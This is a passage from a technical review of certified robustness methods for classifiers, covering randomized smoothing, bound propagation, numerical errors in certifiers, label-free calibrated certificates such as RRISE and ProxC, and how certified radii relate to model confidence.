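The operator can't recompute the ordinary bound after every vote and stop at the first success, because each check is another chance for random variation in the votes to produce a false success. One valid approach is to plan the checks in advance and divide α among them. With checks after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies, each check gets a failure probability of 0.00033, and the first requires 85 votes instead of 84. If 70% of inputs stop at the first check, 20% at the second, and the rest run to the end, the average is 1,270 copies instead of 10,000.

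More efficient methods use a confidence sequence, a bound that remains valid however often the operator checks the results. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, one such method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. It lost almost no certified accuracy. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.9%. A method that adjusts the number of copies to each input saved less time, taking 6.6 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 109.9 seconds on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues' own method takes 0.7 and 10.8 seconds, but it samples from an approximation to the votes, so its radius depends on how good the approximation is.

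Early stopping lowers the average time more than the worst-case time, because a close vote may use every permitted copy. A system with a strict deadline needs a maximum number of copies, after which it abstains.

#### Discarding noisy copies

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that a certificate can be false if the vote share is computed after discarding noisy copies on which the model has low confidence. Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten, and A gets nine-tenths of the remaining votes. A's share appears to be 0.9, but only 0.09 of all copies both passed the filter and voted for A. The proof of the radius formula applies to the share of all copies, because the proportion that the filter discards can change as the input moves.

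In one example, the vote share after filtering gave a radius of 0.19, although the predicted class changed at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total and using the formula with both shares corrects this error. With σ = 0.5 and a single rival class, shares of 0.09 and 0.01 give a radius of 0.25, whereas the filtered shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.64. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid brightness range is safe because every copy still gets a vote.

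### Bound propagation and exact verification

Bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel could take after any change of up to ε, usually in the ℓ∞ norm. It then calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer. If the lowest possible logit margin is above zero, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

Consider a network with two input pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and two hidden units. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero:

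$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.6), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.1.$$

Let $m$ be the logit for "normal" minus the logit for "abnormal". For the image as received, $h_1 = 0.3$, $h_2 = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$, so the prediction is "normal". The ranges for two attack budgets are:

| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
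| $x_2$ | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| $h_1$ | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Lower bound on $m$ | 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.1 = −0.10 |
| Result | certified | not certified |

The prediction is in fact stable at ε = 0.10. The lowest value of $h_1$ requires $x_1$ to be 0.40, and the highest value of $h_2$ requires it to be 0.60. Interval arithmetic combines these values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ even though one pixel can't be 0.40 and 0.60 at once.

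Linear relaxation avoids some of this error by keeping track of how each unit depends on the pixels. At ε = 0.10, the input to the second ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Over that range, a straight line lies on or above the ReLU, which gives $h_2 \le 0.75(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$. The first ReLU's input is always positive, so $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 - x_2$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m \ge 0.25x_1 - 1.75x_2 + 0.475 .$$

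The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 0.40$ and $x_2 = 0.30$, where it equals 0.05. This is above zero, so linear relaxation certifies the prediction that interval arithmetic could not.

Exact verification handles the two possible states of the second ReLU separately. When it is active, $m = 0.7 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.10. When it outputs zero, $m = x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.30 for the pixel values that allow this state. The true minimum of $m$ is therefore 0.10. Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows that the prediction is stable up to a budget of 0.15, twice the 0.075 that interval arithmetic can prove.

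One undecided ReLU required two cases, so thirty could require up to $2^{30}$ combinations, more than a billion. A solver can often rule out many combinations together, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Larger networks have more ReLUs, and a larger ε leaves more of them undecided.

Interval arithmetic takes only about as much computation as two forward passes, but its ranges tend to widen at every layer, and on a deep network with ordinary training they are usually too wide to prove anything. Linear relaxation gives tighter ranges but has to carry expressions for many units through the layers. Mangal and colleagues also list semidefinite programming, which also replaces the exact problem with an easier one. Brau and colleagues judge that verifiers based on such relaxations are still too slow for real-time systems. All these methods need the model's weights and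 are best suited to small networks or to checks that can run overnight.

The choice of norm also affects the comparison with smoothing. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker can change each value by up to 1/255, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.52 to cover every possible change. The largest radius that smoothing can certify with 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 is 1.60, so very few predictions would pass, even though the change to each pixel is tiny.

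### Errors in code that invalidate the proof

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for a Lipschitz-based certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

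Estimates of the Lipschitz constant are one source of error. Many programs use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix to find how far the matrix can stretch it. The estimates approach the true value from below. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a constant of 2. If the power method starts from a vector with equal coordinates, its first three estimates are 1.58, 1.84 and 1.96. If the program stops at 1.58, a margin of 1.0 gives a radius of 0.45 instead of the correct 0.35. A method that approaches the constant from above, such as Gram iteration, avoids this problem because stopping early can only make the radius too small.

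Small errors also multiply across layers. Hu and colleagues train with low-precision numbers and an approximation that gradually makes the matrices less orthogonal, so they restore orthogonality once per epoch. An operator should still check the finished weights. If each of 64 matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.001, the network's Lipschitz constant could be 1.066, and a certified radius of 0.71 should be reduced to 0.66.

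In bound propagation, the program should also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at each step. Preprocessing can cause a much larger error than rounding. If the system divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a radius of 0.71 at the network's input corresponds to only 0.18 in the original image.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Time limit it can meet | Access to the model | Guarantee | Accuracy lost |
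|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | Real time: one forward pass | Train a new network without standard attention | Certain | Large on ImageNet: 57.0% correct, and 41.2% certified and correct at ℓ2 radius 0.14; much smaller on CIFAR-10 |
| Randomized smoothing, fixed number of copies | Seconds to minutes | Predicted classes only, plus noise training or a denoiser | Holds with probability 1 − α for each input | Moderate: 74.4% correct on ImageNet, and 52.4% certified and correct at ℓ2 radius 1.0, with σ = 0.5 |
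| Randomized smoothing with early stopping | About 1 second on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet on average; longer for close votes | As above | As above, if the bound allows for repeated checks | Almost the same as with a fixed number of copies |
| Interval arithmetic | Real time: about two forward passes | Weights, and usually special training | Certain | None if the model is unchanged, but few certificates on deep networks; special training costs accuracy |
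| Linear relaxation | Offline, or online for small networks | Weights | Certain | None if the model is unchanged, but some stable predictions get no certificate |
| Exact verification | Offline, for small networks | Weights | Certain, with a counterexample when it fails | None |

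## Cheaper certificates calibrated on unlabelled data

Randomized smoothing takes thousands of model runs per image because it estimates every vote share from scratch. Two methods from 2026 do most of the sampling in advance, on unlabelled images, and then use only one model run to decide whether to certify a new prediction. But their guarantee is marginal instead of pointwise, so certificates may fail often on some kinds of image.

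### Calibrating without labels

Both methods rely on conformal calibration, which measures a fast procedure's errors on held-out examples and ranks those errors to bound the error on the next example. Conformal methods often need labels, for example to build sets of answers that contain the true class at a stated rate. Here the fast procedure only has to match a slow one, so calibration takes computing time but no labels.

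Suppose a model predicts an image's vote share in a single run. The operator collects ten unlabelled images, records the model's prediction for each, and runs full smoothing on each to get a lower bound on its true vote share.

| Image | Predicted share | Lower bound from sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
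| 5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The operator wants a correction that is too small for at most 20% of new images. For $M$ images and a failure rate γ, the operator sorts the differences from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\gamma) \rceil$. Here 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth smallest difference is 0.08. The operator subtracts 0.08 from every later prediction, so a predicted share of 0.90 becomes 0.82.

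If an eleventh image comes from the same source as the other ten, its difference is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.08 only if it ranks tenth or eleventh, with probability 2/11, or 18%. This holds however inaccurate the low-compute model is, because a less accurate model gets a larger correction. Ten images are too few for a 5% failure rate, which would require the eleventh smallest of ten differences. A 5% rate needs at least 19 images, and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

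### A surrogate that predicts vote shares

*RRISE* applies this calibration to a surrogate, a second network that predicts vote shares from an image without added noise. The procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record each class's share of the votes.
2. Copy the classifier and retrain its last layer to predict these shares.
3. On held-out images, compare the surrogate's highest share $q$ with a sampled lower bound on the true share of the same class, and find the offset δ by the ranking rule.
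4. Run the surrogate once on each new image. Return the class with the highest predicted share and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q - \delta)$.

With σ = 0.25, $q$ = 0.90 and δ = 0.08, the correction reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.23. The guarantee can fail because a sampled lower bound was too high, with probability β, or because the offset was too small for the new image, with probability γ. The total probability of failure is therefore at most β + γ.

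The surrogate might predict a different class from the one that would win the vote. But if $q-\delta$ is above one half and the bound holds, the surrogate's class has more than half of the votes and must win. *RRISE* presents a positive radius as a condition an operator can check in deployment, but the operator can't check whether the bound holds for a given image. The failure budget also covers all images, including those without a positive radius. If the budget is 25% and half of the images get a positive radius, the proof allows up to half of those certificates to be false.

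The experiments compared the surrogate with ordinary smoothing on four image collections. The table gives certified accuracy at radius zero and the number of images after which the surrogate has used less total computation than smoothing. "Adaptive smoothing" refers to two methods that use fewer copies for easier images.

| Collection | Smoothing, 10,000 copies | Surrogate, one run | Break-even against 10,000 copies | Break-even against adaptive smoothing |
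|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,000 images | 276,000–397,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,000 images | 181,000–211,000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,000 images | 165,000–212,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,000 images | 317,000–425,000 |

The first step accounts for nearly all of the upfront computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so running the model on 10,000 copies of each takes 500 million runs. Each later image then needs almost 10,000 fewer runs. A screening programme with a training set of the same size and 2,000 new images a day would save 500 million runs in about 25 days.

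#### The failure budget

This comparison allows a total failure budget of 25%, made up of β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249. Smoothing had the same 25% failure probability, but a much smaller one would barely have reduced its radius. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree and σ is 0.25, lowering the failure probability from 25% to 0.1% only reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.31. The surrogate's radius shrinks far more. The table shows the average offset δ that *RRISE* reports for each budget, followed by the largest radius that this offset allows, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$.

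| Total failure budget | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.02 (0.51) | 0.16 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.13) |
| 10% | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.14 (0.27) | 0.44 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.04) |
| 5% | 0.07 (0.37) | 0.22 (0.19) | 0.57 (none) | 0.45 (0.01) |
| 1% | 0.28 (0.15) | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.76 (none) | 0.66 (none) |

On CIFAR-100 with a 5% budget, the correction lowers even a predicted share of 1.00 to 0.43, so no image can get a positive radius. Certified accuracy should then be zero, because the paper defines it as requiring a corrected share above one half. Yet the paper reports 33.91% for all four budgets, and the figures for the other collections don't change with the budget either. The surrogate's certified accuracies therefore probably count every correct prediction, even those without a positive radius. They show that the surrogate classifies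 about as well as the vote, but not how many predictions it can certify.

A better surrogate needs a smaller offset δ. Retraining all the layers instead of only the last one reduced δ on CIFAR-100 from 0.16 to 0.00 at the 25% budget. An operator should check δ first, since an offset of 0.5 or more rules out every certificate.

#### Images that an attacker has altered

The proof requires exchangeable data, so it doesn't cover images that an attacker has altered, and the failure budget doesn't limit how often the reported radius is too large for them. The surrogate is an ordinary network that processes the image once, without noise, so an attacker can look for a small change that raises its predicted share. Suppose the true vote share at the altered image is 0.52, but the surrogate predicts 0.97. With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.25, the system reports a radius of 0.41, while the true vote share gives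 a radius of only 0.01.

For unaltered images, the radius still estimates how much tampering a prediction could withstand, with the stated average failure rate. But the accept-or-abstain rule needs a valid certificate at the received image, which may have been altered. *RRISE* recommends monitoring or recalibration when the data change, but neither would help with a single altered image.

### Approving predictions on altered inputs

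Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their method, ProxC, for inputs that may have been altered. It replaces the full certificate with a proxy, a cheap check that approves or rejects each prediction. Calibration limits the false-approval rate, which is the share of all inputs on which an attack changed the prediction and the proxy approved it anyway. For a clean input $x$, a received input $\tilde{x}$ and a tolerance τ, the guarantee is

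$$P\bigl(F(\tilde{x}) \ne F(x) \ \text{and the proxy approves } \tilde{x}\bigr) \le \tau$$

for any attack that moves the input by at most ε. Most of the experiments set τ to 5%.

The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the model, and approves the prediction if the model's score for the predicted class is above a threshold λ. To set λ, the operator takes these steps:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate at ε on $n$ clean, unlabelled images that the model did not train on.
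2. Add noise to each image once and record the model's score for the predicted class.
3. Compute a stricter tolerance, $\tau' = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$.
4. Choose the lowest λ for which $(1+k)/(n+1) \le \tau'$, where $k$ is the number of images that score above λ but have no certificate.

With τ = 5%, ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the stricter tolerance is 2.7%. For 500 calibration images, at most 12 uncertified ones may score above the threshold.

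#### Why only the clean input has to be exchangeable

An attack within ε can change a prediction only if the clean image has no certificate at ε. A false approval therefore happens only when the clean image is uncertified and the proxy approves the received image. The attacker cannot change whether the clean image has a certificate, but can try to make approval more likely.

The noise limits the attacker's success because the chance of approval, averaged over the noise, changes slowly as the image moves, for the same reason that vote shares do in randomized smoothing. If the proxy approves uncertified clean images at a rate of at most τ′, moving every image by up to ε can raise that rate to at most τ. The calibration images therefore have to be exchangeable with the hidden clean inputs, but the received inputs can differ from those clean inputs in any way the attack budget allows.

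The attacker must not know the noise in advance or control which clean images arrive. An operator should also limit resubmissions, because if the proxy has a 10% chance of approving an altered image, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one approval.

#### Results on ImageNet

An operator can use the proxy alone or with a fallback that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested both on ImageNet with ε = 0.14. In the table's two proxy rows, "certified" means the system approved the prediction, and the error is the share of all images that the proxy approved but full smoothing could not certify.

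| Method | Certified share | Certified accuracy | Error | Model runs for the certificate | Model runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 56.1% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | at least 56.1% | 2.3% | 779 | 829 |

The count of one run for the certificate excludes the 50 noisy copies that determine the predicted class. With these included, the proxy alone needs 39 times fewer runs than full smoothing. A variant with even fewer runs takes both the class and the approval from one noisy copy, but its prediction depends on a single random draw.

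The fallback approves slightly more images than full smoothing because the proxy approves 2.3% that smoothing does not certify, in addition to the 70.1% that it does. The fallback reduces computation by a factor of 2.4 at ε = 0.14, but only 1.3 at ε = 0.5, where the proxy rejects three-quarters of the images. In tests by Lin and colleagues, early stopping reduced computation by a factor of five, starting from 100,000 copies. It also keeps the guarantee for each input, so an operator considering the fallback should try early stopping first. An operator can also combine the two.

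The proxy approves fewer images as the attack budget ε grows. It approved 46% at ε = 0.25 and 29% at ε = 0.5, while smoothing approved 65% and 55%. At ε = 0.75, calibration failed and the proxy approved no images. More sampling during calibration helps. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a proxy for a vision transformer with a denoiser approved 39% of images at ε = 0.75, compared with 60% for smoothing.

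Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break randomized smoothing. The average false-approval rate stayed below 2% at every attack budget, within the 5% tolerance. A harder test would be an attack also designed to raise the proxy's score.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.12, the stricter tolerance is 3.0%. The standard deviation of the error across calibration sets was 1.7 percentage points with 100 images per set and 0.3 with 5,000. If the scanner changes, the operator can recalibrate on recent unlabelled images, provided nobody has tampered with them.

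#### Results on a language model

The proxy also works on text. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on their edit-distance experiment's news-topic classifier, which is based on the language model RoBERTa. The full certificate deletes words at random instead of adding noise and covers any combination of edits, but the proxy covers only insertions.

| Words the attacker can insert | Full certificate: certified share | Proxy: approved share | Error, as a share of all articles | Error, as a share of approved articles |
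|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

The error meets the 5% tolerance in every row, but at five insertions nearly three-quarters of the approved articles have no full certificate. The tolerance limits false approvals as a share of all inputs. To bound them as a share of approved inputs, an operator has to divide the tolerance by the approved share. When that share is 4.5%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection. The missing certificates don't mean that an attack exists for each of these articles, and almost all of the approved predictions were correct.

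### Sampling rewordings without a worst-case guarantee

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, measure how often random rewordings change a language model's output. Their method, RoMA, makes up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing words with others of similar meaning. It runs the classifier on each version and records the confidence of the runner-up class. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses it to estimate the probability that a random rewording changes the prediction. The method doesn't need labels or access to the model's weights.

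RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true proportion on networks small enough for exact counting. RoMA took under 16 minutes on collision-avoidance networks for which exact counting had not finished after 24 hours. Levy and colleagues also found that robustness varied between categories within the same task.

RoMA assumes that changes occur at random, as with a scratched camera lens or a faulty connection. If one rewording in 1,000 changes the class, the prediction is 99.9% robust by this measure, but an attacker needs only that one rewording. A random sample of 1,000 would miss it about 37% of the time. The proxy's guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the worst change within ε for every input, because it averages only over the inputs. RoMA averages over the changes as well, so an operator can use it to study accidental typos or paraphrases but not to rule out an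 attack. It also needs up to 1,000 runs per sentence, which isn't much less compute than smoothing.

### What "at most 5% on average" permits in one subgroup

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how unevenly the proxy's errors fall across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At ε = 0.12, 6% of approved images had no full certificate. The figure was 4% for ships and 12% for cats and deer. Most of the errors had scores just above the threshold.

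The guarantee allows much larger differences. Suppose 300 of 10,000 mammograms are abnormal, and an attacker alters all 300 so that the classifier labels them normal. If the proxy approves every one, the false-approval rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. This is within the 5% tolerance, even though the system has missed every abnormal mammogram.

Calibrating each clinic or scanner model separately would limit the errors within each one. Each would need at least 62 calibration images at ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and several hundred for stable results. But without labels, the operator can't calibrate separately for abnormal mammograms.

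Lowering the tolerance to τ = 0.1% also helps, because the expected number of false approvals is then at most 10 in 10,000, so on average at most 3% of the abnormal images could be among them. But at the same ε and σ, this requires about 6,000 calibration images and a much higher threshold. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.12, even lowering τ from 10% to 2% cut the approved share from 60% to 30%.

Ordinary smoothing with a failure probability of 0.001 limits the chance of a false certificate to that value for each abnormal image separately. The expected number of false certificates among the 300 abnormal images is therefore at most 0.3.

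## Why a certificate often repeats the model's own confidence

An operator who uses certificates against attacks might also hope that small certified radii indicate wrong predictions. Low confidence already does this to some extent and takes no extra computation, so the radius helps only if it ranks predictions differently. If two scores rank every input in the same order, they have the same AUROC, and using either one to select predictions at a given coverage gives the same predictions and the same selective risk.

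### One Lipschitz constant for every input

For a Lipschitz network, the radius $R = M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ ranks predictions in the same order as the logit margin $M$, because $L$ is the same for every input. Requiring a radius of at least ε is the same as requiring a margin of at least $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. With L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the margin must be at least 0.35.

With three or more classes, the margin and the softmax confidence can rank two inputs in opposite orders. Logits of 4, 2 and 2 give a margin of 2.0 and a confidence of 0.79. Logits of 4, 2.1 and −5 give a smaller margin, 1.9, but a higher confidence, 0.87. In such cases, the radius ranks the inputs in the same order as the margin.

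The true distance to the nearest change of class need not increase with the margin. Suppose $\sqrt{2}L$ is 1, image A has a margin of 0.4 and a true distance of 0.5, and image B has a margin of 0.3 and a true distance of 2.0. The certified radii, 0.4 and 0.3, are valid lower bounds, but they rank A as more robust, even though B is farther from a change of class. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if its margins and true distances rank all inputs the same way, and point out that a Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee this.

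Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely ranking images by margin matches ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They tested 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models trained to resist attacks, and estimated each distance with an attack that searches for the nearest change of class. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 for all but two models. The two rankings agree on about 64% of image pairs when τ is 0.28 and about 92% when it is 0.85. For most of these models, then, even an exact distance would largely repeat the margin's ranking. They add that a small distance can't show whether a prediction is wrong, since the input could be on either side of the boundary.

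### Vote shares as a confidence score

With randomized smoothing, the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ strictly increases with the vote share $p$. At σ = 0.5, a share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. If every image gets the same σ and the same number of noisy copies, ranking images by radius gives the same order as ranking them by vote share. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) accordingly treats the vote share as the smoothed classifier's prediction confidence.

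Early stopping can change this order for reasons unrelated to the model. If all 100 copies of one image agree, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.933. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies of another agree, the bound is about 0.943, so the second image gets the larger radius even though its vote is less unanimous. Radii from early stopping are fine for deciding whether a prediction passes at ε, but not for ranking images.

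The formula that also uses the runner-up's share can rank images differently from the winning share alone. Suppose one image has shares of 0.60 and 0.40 for its top two classes, and another has 0.55 and 0.05. At σ = 0.5, the usual formula gives radii of 0.13 and 0.06, while the one with both shares gives 0.13 and 0.44. The two formulas differ much as confidence and margin do, but both use only vote shares.

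The vote share can differ greatly from the original model's softmax confidence, because a noisy copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a two-class model that puts 95% of the copies in the same class but is barely confident about any of them. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius would be 0.41.

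They also plotted radius against softmax score for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found very little correlation. Some ImageNet images had a radius above 0.9, close to the maximum of about 0.95, but a softmax score below 0.1. Smoothing can therefore rank images differently from the softmax score, but its ranking doesn't necessarily separate correct predictions from wrong ones any better.

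### Certificates that adapt to the input

A certificate can also change the ranking if it uses the model's slope near each input instead of one constant for all inputs. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gives a bound of this kind. For predicted class $c$ and rival class $j$, let $S_j(x)$ be the largest slope of $z_c - z_j$ within some distance $r_0$ of $x$. The prediction is then stable within

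$$R(x) = \min\left(r_0,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{S_j(x)}\right).$$

If $r_0$ is large enough, an image with a margin of 2.0 and a local slope of 10 gets a radius of 0.20, while one with a margin of 1.0 and a slope of 2 gets 0.50. The paper argues that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. A global constant has to be large enough to cover the sharp changes, even in the flat regions where a local constant can be small.

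Bound propagation also adapts to the input, because the ranges it computes depend on which ReLU units are active nearby. In the earlier example, the two-pixel network had a margin of 0.3 at pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2, and interval arithmetic certified the prediction up to a budget of 0.075. At pixel values of 0.3 and 0.1, the margin is still 0.3 and the confidence is still 0.57, but the certified budget doubles to 0.15. The second hidden unit is inactive at this image, so small changes to the pixels affect the output less. The exact distances to the decision boundary are 0.15 for the first image and 0.25 for the second.

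The operator has to bound the local slope, not just estimate it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses a separate local Lipschitz constant for each input and rival class. A program that estimates these constants by sampling points near the input may miss the steepest point and report a radius that is too large.

### When stability carries information about correctness

Whether a new ranking helps to find errors depends on what can already be learned from the model's scores. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied this for checks that alter an image slightly and test whether the predicted class changes. They used six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression.

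Let $\Delta = z(x') - z(x)$ be the movement of the logits when an alteration turns $x$ into $x'$. If the predicted class changes, then

$$M(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 .$$

The proof is short. Let $c$ be the original class.

1. Since the prediction changed, some other class $j$ now has a logit at least as high as that of $c$.
2. Before the alteration, $c$ was ahead of $j$ by at least the margin $M(x)$.
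3. The alteration must therefore have moved $j$ up relative to $c$ by at least that much, so $\Delta_j - \Delta_c \ge M(x)$.
4. The difference $\Delta_j - \Delta_c$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_c^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$.

Suppose the logits for "normal" and "abnormal" are 3.0 and 1.0, so the margin is 2.0. If blurring moves them by −0.9 and +0.8, then $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is 1.70, which is below the margin, so the class can't change. If blurring moves them by −1.2 and +1.0, the value is 2.21, which is above the margin, and the class changes because the new logits are 1.8 and 2.0. A large movement doesn't always change the class, since adding 5 to both logits leaves the margin at 2.0.

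The Lipschitz certificate uses the same inequality but replaces the measured movement with its upper bound, $L\varepsilon$. In both cases, whether the class can change depends on the margin and the movement. The model's ordinary output already contains the margin, so only the movement can add information.

Kalita and Singh turn this into a redundancy condition. Suppose that, among images with the same logits, the movements have the same distribution for correct and wrong predictions. Then knowing whether the class changed doesn't alter the probability that the prediction is correct:

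$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, \text{stability}) = P(\text{correct} \mid z).$$

For example, a model might give 200 images identical logits and classify 160 of them correctly and 40 wrongly. If blurring changes the class of 10% of each group, it changes 16 correct predictions and 4 wrong ones. The original accuracy on the changed images is then 80%, the same as for all 200 images. If blurring instead changes 5% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, only 8 of the 28 changed predictions (29%) were correct, so the blur test adds information that the logits lack.

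Under the redundancy condition, no score that combines the logits with stability can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the logits alone. But softmax confidence may not be that best score, so a stability check could have a higher AUROC than confidence simply because confidence makes poor use of the logits.

The same reasoning applies to certificates. The radius of a Lipschitz network is calculated from the logits and a constant, so it adds no information beyond the logits, however they move when the input is altered. A local certificate can add information only if the local slope tends to differ between correct and wrong predictions with the same logits. In randomized smoothing, the noisy copies are the altered inputs, so the vote share helps judge the original prediction only if noise moves the logits differently for correct and wrong predictions.

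Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference on clean images. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. They expect the condition to fail when noise or an attack has distorted the logits, because blurring may partly undo the distortion.

### A no-flip rule based on the margin

The flip inequality also lets an operator use the margin alone to predict whether mild alterations will change the class. Kalita and Singh use the same kind of label-free calibration as the surrogate and proxy methods:

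1. Apply all the alterations to each of $n$ unlabelled images and record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest movement of its logits.
2. Choose the threshold from these values by the ranking rule used for the surrogate, with γ as the permitted failure rate.
3. Approve a new prediction if its margin is above the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration images and a failure rate γ of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. The rule approves a prediction only if its margin is above the threshold. If one of the alterations would change an approved prediction, the flip inequality implies that the new image's value is at least as high as its margin, so the value is also above the threshold. For exchangeable images, a value exceeds the threshold with probability at most γ. The probability that the rule approves a prediction that one of the alterations would change is therefore at most γ. Each new image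 takes only one model run.

Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs across seven networks, four image collections and three random seeds. Each run used 1,000 test images.

| Permitted failure rate | Share of images approved | Average failure rate | Failure rate in the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The failure rate stayed within the limit in every run and was usually far below it. The rule is this cautious because it treats every movement as if it went entirely toward closing the margin, so it also does not approve many stable predictions. At the 5% setting, it approved 63.5% of images from STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, with a transformer, but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images with a convolutional network.

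At this setting, 98.9% of approved predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. Since the rule is only a threshold on the margin, this is evidence that the margin is a guide to correctness.

The rule covers the six alterations at the tested strengths, not every change within some distance. Some of these alterations move images much farther than ordinary certificates can cover. The two-degree rotation moved CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, by an average ℓ2 distance of 15.2, whereas randomized smoothing with 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5 can certify at most 1.91. But the guarantee doesn't cover the much smaller changes an attacker can choose to raise the margin of a wrong class above the threshold.

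It also doesn't cover a change in the data. Kalita and Singh calibrated the rule on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones. None of the predictions it approved changed under the alterations, but it was almost useless because it approved at most 0.8% of the images.

### Certifying a confidence score

Ordinary smoothing certifies the class but discards the softmax scores of the noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues average these scores instead of counting votes, and certify that the average stays above a chosen level. If the average score for the predicted class is $\bar{s}$, it stays above $t$ for any change smaller than

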